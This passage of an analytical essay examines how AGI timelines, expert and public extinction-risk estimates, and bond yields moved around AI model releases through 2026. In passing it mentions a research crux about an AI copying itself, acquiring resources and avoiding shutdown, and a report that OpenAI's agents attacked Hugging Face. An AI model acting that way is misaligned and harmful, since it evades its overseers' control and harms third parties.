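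Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, if half the time needed to improve a model is spent waiting for computers, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast.

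METR also described weaknesses in its main estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the baseline period, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But further automation could speed up progress beyond METR's estimate.

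Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of what METR considered most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but he argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements. Mother Jones reported that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

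The study nevertheless had a large effect on the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Lifland moved his median for AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently come in 2027 "after all". Their colleagues also expected such AI in 2027, and members of the group gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The group named METR's report as its biggest source of evidence, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

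A doubled pace isn't enough by itself to justify 2027. Take a milestone that was four years away in November 2026 at the old pace:

| Pace from November 2026 | Milestone arrives |
| --- | --- |
| 1.3 times the old pace, constant | late 2029 |
| twice the old pace, constant | late 2028 |
| twice the old pace, doubling again every year | early 2028 |
| twice the old pace, doubling again every six months | late 2027 |

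AGI by 2027 would require progress to keep accelerating quickly. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it said it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

### What caused the revisions?

The forecasters linked the November revision of Lifland's median to METR's report. The release dates alone might suggest that Claude Fable 5.2 caused it, since that model came out four days after the report. The report may have mattered less than the forecasters thought, because Mowshowitz had already written in mid-October that timelines to recursive self-improvement kept shrinking.

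Forecasts can also move without a new model, when better measurements change the estimated speed of past progress. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its time-horizon test and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, interpreted the new figures as showing that the horizon was growing tenfold each year, and called this suggestive of a three-year median for AGI.

Sometimes forecasters change their forecasts just because they have thought more about them. One commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his numbers again, he moved towards slightly longer timelines and said his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

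To measure how a release affects forecasts, researchers would need to question a panel just before and just after it, and question a comparison group twice in a week without major AI news to see how much answers change anyway. The best substitute so far is forecasters' own lists of reasons for changing their forecasts, such as Greenblatt's or the AI Futures Project's, though people don't always know what changed their minds.

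### Why the forecasts diverge

Forecasters who see the same news can move in opposite directions because they started with different expectations. Greenblatt had considered very rapid progress plausible in 2025, so merely fast progress made his timeline longer, though it would have shortened a sceptic's. METR's report surprised its own team, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly because he already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their internal progress. He thinks people who changed theirs a lot should have done so months earlier, but he still puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

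The forecasts also cover different milestones. Better coding agents help show when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, but they do little to show that a robot can build a model car. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo expected automated coding by mid-2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI around 2050. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile because Kokotajlo expects automated coding to lead quickly to everything else.

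That disagreement is partly about which evidence to trust. On 18 November OpenAI published its own study of how AI affects its research. Using a measure similar to METR's, the study found only a small increase in the rate of progress, although many employees used AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Mother Jones judged OpenAI's data richer than what METR could publish. OpenAI and Anthropic may be moving at different speeds, so OpenAI's result doesn't refute METR's. But it does make it riskier to treat Anthropic's acceleration as typical of the industry.

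The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI coping with much shorter tasks in real work. On his reading, the length of real task that OpenAI's AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. He uses little data from Anthropic because it has released less detail than OpenAI, whereas METR's estimate rests on Anthropic alone and on tasks that are easy to check. Naam and the AI Futures Project could therefore both be describing their evidence correctly and still give opposite advice about which way to move an AGI timeline.

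## How have estimates of existential risk moved, among experts and the public?

An earlier AGI date leaves less time to make AI safe, so forecasters who shorten their timelines have some reason to raise their P(doom) too. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts brought their median AGI date forward by more than 15 years, but their answers about extinction changed much less. Far more people have now heard such answers.

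### AI Impacts' extinction questions

AI Impacts has asked researchers about the worst outcomes of advanced AI in all four of its surveys. In the oldest question, researchers divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

A newer question asks how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In 2023 AI Impacts also put two variants of it to other randomly chosen respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. The last row of the table comes from AI Impacts' next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

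| Question | Survey | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| the same, within 100 years | 2023 | 5% | 14.4% |
| people's inability to control AI causes it | 2023 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | Dec 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the outcome in the third row can't be more likely than the one in the first. Researchers' median estimate for it was nevertheless twice as high, presumably because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The median therefore differed as much between two wordings in one survey as it did between 2023 and 2024.

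The doubling of the median also overstates the change, because people answer in round numbers. If 51 of 101 researchers say 5% and the other 50 say 10%, the median is 5%. If one person then switches from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises by about 0.05 percentage points. The mean in AI Impacts' surveys rose by about two percentage points, which suggests a small increase in concern.

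The share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance shows the same pattern. In the journal version of the 2023 results, by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, it was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. In the 2024 survey it was 51% across the three versions of the extinction question, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. About a quarter of researchers gave 25% or more.

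AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 survey and got 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake. Comparisons with 2022 are less reliable than those with 2023 because AI Impacts widened the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, according to its methods *FAQ*.

People who ignore the invitation may differ from those who answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 after reading the questions, because he thought many were written from the perspective of "AI-doomers". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported his objection. If many sceptics did the same, the published estimates are too high. But AI Impacts thinks it reaches too few researchers at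 frontier companies, who publish less than they used to. Some of them are among the most worried people in the field, so missing them could make the estimates too low, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about other risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% of researchers thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

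AI Impacts published these 2024 answers during the September 2026 panic about extinction, so a reader could easily have mistaken the doubled median for a reaction to GPT-6 Astra. Portfolio correctly concluded that the worry was years old.

### Surveys after the September alarm

Cybernews, a technology site, surveyed 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That is no higher than the 51% in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, so the comparison shows no sign that two years of releases and a month of alarming headlines had made researchers more pessimistic.

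This is weak evidence, though, because with 103 people, chance alone could move such a share by ten points either way, and because Cybernews asked about a catastrophe rather than extinction or disempowerment. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the respondents' regions (44% were from Europe) but no response rate. Nearly half of the respondents expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. As the greatest risk of the next ten years, 38% chose misuse by people and 20% chose AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

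In November, Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported a much wider spread of answers from 50 Nordic researchers and experts. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet had asked them whether AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Others called it low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said nobody knew enough to give an estimate.

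Who is surveyed can affect estimates of existential risk more than anything that happens in AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about AI and extinction. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers had adapted AI Impacts' question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, but the main reason for the difference is probably that people who go to such an event are already worried about the risk.

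Published estimates of "catastrophic" risk can also cover events far milder than extinction. In June 2026 researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published a study of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years if nobody took extra precautions. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) gives the definition as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (a threshold Hurricane Katrina passed), or comparable harm. The categories overlap, so readers can't add the 18 probabilities together. The study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes its figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

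### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts could win prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accurate forecasts. The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years.

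| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was several times more likely than extinction, which would kill nearly everyone. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the highest median for extinction in any group was 4.75%, from experts on existential risk in general. Individual answers varied much more than the medians. The middle 90% of answers from experts and superforecasters together ranged from practically zero to 37%.

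After months of argument, the two groups still disagreed almost as much as before, perhaps because they hadn't argued well enough. Many of the superforecasters were new to AI, and some participants on each side thought the other side hadn't engaged with their best points.

### Sceptics and worriers argue for eight weeks

The institute tested that explanation in 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read the same background material, talked to experts and questioned one another.

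The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each median moved towards the other by a fifth of its starting value. The concerned group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics', and it's hard to attribute that gap to misunderstanding when it remained after eight weeks of explanation.

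The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could, without human help, copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Averaged over both possible answers, the participants expected this to narrow the gap between them by about one percentage point, from about 20.

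That is a very small effect for such an alarming discovery. If sceptics could learn that AI can survive on its own and still put the risk of catastrophe far below the concerned group's estimate, a benchmark record should hardly change their minds. Both sides would mostly interpret the same release according to what they already believed.

The two groups were much closer on a broader question about a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. So the sceptics did see risks in AI, but they expected the world to change slowly, with people adapting along the way, and thought that killing nearly everyone this century would be extremely difficult. No single model could confirm or refute such general expectations about how the world works.

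### Rapid progress and the risk of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked an expert panel how the risk depends on the speed of progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. If AI advances rapidly, the panel attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. The forecasters disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents, and some expected protective rules to follow before anything killed 10% of humanity.

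On this view, a surprisingly strong model can raise P(doom) without doing anything dangerous, by making the fast scenario more likely. A frightening accident could raise or lower P(doom), since it is evidence of danger but might also lead to better protection.

AI systems now make such forecasts too. In September 2026, the economist Tim Harford wrote in the Financial Times about the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project whose contributors include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the research on superforecasters. Its AI forecasters put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. Their probability of extinction must be lower still, because the other seven billion people would also have to die.

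Each of these estimates was made only once, so they don't show any movement yet. The project also covers much smaller harms, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Some of these may happen soon, and researchers could then compare the forecasts with events. Errors in the forecasts of smaller harms would be a reason to distrust the forecasts of huge disasters, although accuracy wouldn't prove the larger forecasts right.

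Asking a chatbot for its P(doom) is much less informative. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% figure matches the researchers' latest median. As the paper acknowledges, the models' answers probably reflected published polls and their developers' choices. Treating those answers as a second opinion would therefore count the researchers' views twice.

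### Three people's statements over time

A person's dated statements should show changes of mind more directly than surveys do, but few people have answered the same question twice in the same terms. Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano (who once led alignment research at OpenAI) have each made at least two dated statements.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
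| Hinton | Dec 2024 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction within 30 years |
| Hinton | Sept 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Amodei | 2023 | 10–25% | something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" |
| Christiano | Apr 2023 | 22% | AI takes over |
| Christiano | Apr 2023 | 46% | humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
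| Christiano | Sept 2026 | "meaningful risk" | irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" |

Hinton's estimate seems to have stayed the same or fallen, but it now covers a much shorter period. A constant risk of 10% per decade amounts to 27% over 30 years (1 − 0.9³), which is above his earlier range. He may have become more worried, or he may always have thought that most of the danger lay in the first decade. His latest statement was also a response to someone else's figure. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he told the BBC's Newsnight that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

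Amodei's 25% in 2025 is the top of the range he gave two years earlier, so he may have raised his estimate or just stated the same one more briefly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the earlier statement, which included harm done by people, organisations and governments as well as by AI acting on its own, whereas his 2025 wording is vague enough to cover almost anything.

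In 2023, Christiano published separate probabilities for several outcomes in "My views on 'doom'". He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported his new statement as a change of view. The statement sounds more urgent, but he gave no number, and the phrase "meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 40%.

Yoshua Bengio's statements have the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying in 2023 that the chance of catastrophe was 20%. He has also said that the world is playing Russian roulette, which taken literally means a one-in-six chance of death, though he presumably wasn't making a forecast.

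### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September 2026, a few days after the launches of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before 2030, and accused executives of sounding calmer in the press than in private. He objected to a race to build AI that improves itself, but gave no probability of extinction.

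Evan Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low, so his warning was not about the two new models. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* included that qualification, but many other articles left it out. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that Coxon was right and that his own job had been to think about how to prevent such an outcome.

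Other researchers soon gave higher figures, collected in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. The 10%, 50% and 70% figures are not directly comparable because they are estimates of different things. For example, if Williams thought regulation or a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would lower the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

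Numbers also changed as people repeated them. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes his estimate of at least 10% over ten years as a 10% chance of destruction by 2030, perhaps confusing Hubinger's deadline with Coxon's. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, Hubinger's minimum would come to about 4% by the end of 2030.

Most of this was already familiar to people in the field. Hinton had given similar odds for years, and half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey had given at least 10%, though for a broader event and with no deadline. The new part was that a senior safety researcher at a leading company had said it plainly to an enormous audience. Harford wondered whether the tweet provoked a strong reaction because OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, or because Hubinger had ended the sentence about killing all humans with a "maniacally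 cheery exclamation mark".

### What the public thinks

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
| --- | --- |
| Nov 2021 | 37% |
| Dec 2022 | 38% |
| Aug 2023 | 52% |
| Aug 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

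Pew ran the second survey about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and concern had barely changed. Concern then rose by 14 points in eight months, but the surveys can't separate the effect of GPT-4 from the effect of the warnings in spring 2023. Over the next two years, AI companies released far better models, and concern stayed where it was. Public opinion seems to have moved once, when AI became a big story, and then stopped responding to releases.

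The polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race, which Pew's question doesn't cover. In April 2023, soon after GPT-4 and the pause letter, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that summer. The models of 2025 were much more capable than GPT-4, so this concern didn't simply rise with capability either.

Polls from September 2026 look more alarming. Public First polled about 2,100 American adults for Politico from the 13th to the 15th, the week after Coxon resigned. Kommersant's *Politico: 63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса* reports that 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In each of the six countries Public First polled, more than half of adults saw at least a moderate risk, according to Digi24's *Panica legată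 de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

The 63% and YouGov's 43% come from different questions, so the 20-point gap between them is not evidence of a rise. Someone can see a moderate risk without feeling concerned, and Public First hadn't asked its question before the alarm. The public may well have become more frightened in September, but only a poll that repeats an older question could show by how much.

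Answers on policy vary with the wording too. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31% wanted to continue. The same month, Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until there were safety rules, and 68% supported it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

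### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Shendruk calls talk of extinction an "existential distraction" from harms AI is already causing, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes. Many critics have made the same complaint since 2023. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this psychological claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

Three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about AI's immediate harms, as critics claim. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, described its immediate harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how worried they were about various risks.

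Headlines about extinction from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms. In all three experiments, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't settle whether talk of extinction crowds out other subjects in newspapers or parliaments, where space and time are limited. The experiment also used only a few headlines, so it couldn't reproduce a month like September 2026, when people came across the subject everywhere.

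### Does a P(doom) mean anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that forecasters of AI extinction have neither a set of similar past events to count nor a tested theory from which to calculate the risk. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, and an astronomer can estimate the risk from an asteroid by calculating its orbit, even if no asteroid of that size has ever hit a city. Forecasts of AI extinction rely on personal judgement instead, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw no reason to think that a forecaster's judgement on this subject was better than anyone else's.

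Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and adds that averaging the estimates doesn't help. This is mostly right, because averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone makes because they lack the same evidence. Grace and colleagues also warned that the researchers they surveyed showed signs of being poor forecasters.

People who defend the numbers mostly accept that they are judgements, but reply that everyone who takes a position on AI policy is already making one, and that using words instead of numbers only hides it. In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Christiano's "meaningful risk" and Politico's "moderate" risk could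 be read just as broadly. The 0.12% and 20% in the adversarial collaboration may both be badly wrong, but they show how much the two sides disagreed.

A rough number can also be enough for a decision. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and would reduce the probability of extinction by a tenth of whatever it is now. Counting only the eight billion people alive today:

| Probability of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
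| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80 million | $1,250 |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | $125,000 |
| 0.00001% | 80 | $1.25 billion |

American regulators often approve rules that cost more than $10 million for each life they are expected to save. By that standard, the measure is worth its cost at either 10% or 0.1%, so a government wouldn't need to decide whether Hubinger or the superforecasters were right. At 0.00001%, it would cost far more than it was worth.

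Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest at the bottom of the table. People find it very hard to tell one chance in a thousand from one in ten million, and no forecaster has a long enough record to show that they can. The assumption that the measure would remove a tenth of the risk is no better supported than the estimates of the risk. A sceptical government could reasonably ask first for evidence of the measure's effect, since engineers can test whether a safety measure works on existing models.

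## Do financial markets react to model releases?

Some economists try to infer investors' beliefs about AI from the prices of long-term government bonds because investors, unlike most forecasters, lose money when they are wrong. These bonds trade every working day, so researchers can compare prices before and after any release.

### Why interest rates might reveal beliefs about AI

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. Transformative AI means AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival. People who expect AI to make them much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect AI to kill them also have less reason to save. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more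 interest to attract savings.

Uncertainty has the opposite effect. Someone who can't tell whether AI will make her rich or take her job may save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. In a simple version of the theory:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of extinction + γ × expected growth − allowance for uncertainty

Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If γ is 2, an extra percentage point of annual growth raises the interest rate by two points. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, so if all investors agreed with him, real rates would be about one point higher than if they saw no risk.

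The equation gives the same result for a world of unlimited plenty ("bliss") as for extinction ("doom"), because savings would be useless in either. Interest rates therefore can't show which of the two investors expect.

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't reflected in interest rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Economists also disagree about how closely rates follow growth. Chow and colleagues found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real rates, but several earlier studies, many of them using shorter-term rates, found a weak or negative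 relationship.

### Bond yields around 30 releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, but a change around a release might show how investors interpreted the news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) look for such changes in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It examines the yields of ordinary US government bonds (Treasuries) and inflation-protected ones (TIPS). A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures, and it falls when the bond's price rises.

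The study measures the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and again with 30 days on each side. The windows start early because some outsiders see models before the public does. METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

On average, bond yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities they fell by more than ten basis points, or 0.1 percentage points. A ten-basis-point fall raises the price of a ten-year bond that pays out only at the end by about 1%.

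Bond yields change all the time, so Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to see whether the fall could be chance. The permutation test measures the change in yields around 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates in each calendar year as there were real releases. If few of these sets produce a change as extreme as the one around the real releases, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The permutation test assumes that release dates are random within each year, which may be wrong if companies hurry to answer each other's launches. The time-shift test avoids this assumption by keeping the real pattern of dates and shifting the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It assumes instead that yields behave similarly throughout the period. It also needs a long run of data after each release, so it excludes releases after 7 July 2025.

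Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases and yields were unrelated and the test's assumptions held. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values are corrected for testing many bonds at once, since one of them may look unusual by luck.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
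| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| AGI forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| AGI forecast moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, only the 15-day permutation test gives a significant result after the correction. In the 30-day permutation test, 10-, 15- and 20-year Treasuries each had a p-value of 0.04 before the correction.

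The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI*, published in July 2025, made a stronger claim from less data. It used 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, including some by DeepSeek, and left out 2025 because of that year's tariff announcements. Yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average, and the paper concluded that investors had become less optimistic about growth, less inclined to expect extremely good or bad outcomes, or both.

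Around model releases, yields moved by ordinary amounts but tended to fall. Andrews and Farboodi had expected larger moves than usual, sometimes up and sometimes down, because that is what should happen if releases bring important news. The tendency to fall is odd because investors who noticed it could profit by buying bonds before each release, and their buying should make the pattern disappear.

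### Good and bad news about AI progress

Some releases are disappointing, so averaging all of them could hide opposite reactions. The 2026 version groups releases by how the median date for Metaculus's harder AGI question changed between 15 trading days before the release and 15 after. The median moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the group of 17. That group shows a fall in each part of the sample (late 2022 and 2023, 2024, and 2025), though these estimates are less precise. Yields showed no significant change around the other 13.

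A more direct test compares yield changes with the size of the forecast changes. Over 15-day windows, yields tended to fall further when the AGI median moved further forward, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries (1 would mean identical rankings). The p-value for all the bonds together was 0.003, but it was 0.441 with yield changes measured over 30-day windows, so the relationship is much less secure than the 15-day result suggests.

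Yields fell after good news about AI progress but did not rise after bad news, which is also puzzling. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 bad-news releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 good-news releases and still rose by 0.5 points around the other 13. But that probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the earliest releases.

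### Overlapping windows and other news

A window running from 30 trading days before a release to 30 trading days after it covers 61 trading days. There were 16 release dates in 2025, so the average trading day that year fell inside nearly four windows.

Andrews and Farboodi handle overlapping windows with a regression that divides each day's change in yields among the releases whose windows include it. This works fully only if the effects add together and every release in a group has the same effect, but GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 probably didn't affect people's views of AI equally.

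The effect of other news is harder to rule out. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The study therefore repeats the analysis, leaving out every possible set of one, two or three release dates in turn. Yields still fell around the releases with good news, but the result became statistically insignificant when certain pairs or trios were left out. For longer-term bonds, the fall remained significant after adjustments for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. These checks make it unlikely that a single coincidence explains the fall, but the three broad indices used for the adjustments can't capture everything that moves bond yields.

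The timing is also a problem, because yields started to fall ten to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before the release. Leaks and rumours could explain this, but METR had access to GPT-4.5 for only a week before launch, and many rumours are wrong. The earlier the fall begins, the more likely it is that something other than the model caused it.

### Why would yields fall?

Even if releases do lower yields, the study does not directly measure what investors believe. In the simple theory, lower yields mean lower expected growth, a smaller chance of doom or bliss, or more uncertainty. Uncertainty should matter more for distant years than for near ones, but Andrews and Farboodi found no sign of that difference. They calculate that the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the annual chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points, or a mixture of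 the two.

The second figure adds up to 2.93 points over 30 releases. Unless the chance rose again between releases, investors must have started with an annual chance of at least 2.93%, which amounts to about 59% over 30 years. Bond investors are unlikely to have believed this before ChatGPT came out. The estimate is also unstable. The paper's first version put the fall per release at 0.132 points, and the September 2025 version put it at 0.208. Andrews and Farboodi call their latest figures surprisingly large and some of the assumptions behind them implausible.

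A smaller chance of doom or bliss can't be the whole explanation, even within the theory. Ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries would both be worthless to their owners after extinction, so a change in that risk should move both prices by the same proportion. But at long maturities, ordinary Treasuries gained more, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

Other economists think yields could fall because investors have become more hopeful about AI. AI might make shareholders richer but threaten the wages of people who keep their savings in safe bonds. Those people would save more, and interest rates could fall while the economy grew faster. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Maresca's earlier model (2025), expectations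 of transformative AI push interest rates up. The predicted direction for interest rates therefore depends on who gains from AI and what they do with the money.

Ricardo Caballero proposes a related explanation, in which the gains go mainly to wealthy households. They save a larger share of their wealth than other people do, so total saving rises and interest rates fall. Unlike Maresca's, this explanation doesn't require anyone to become poorer.

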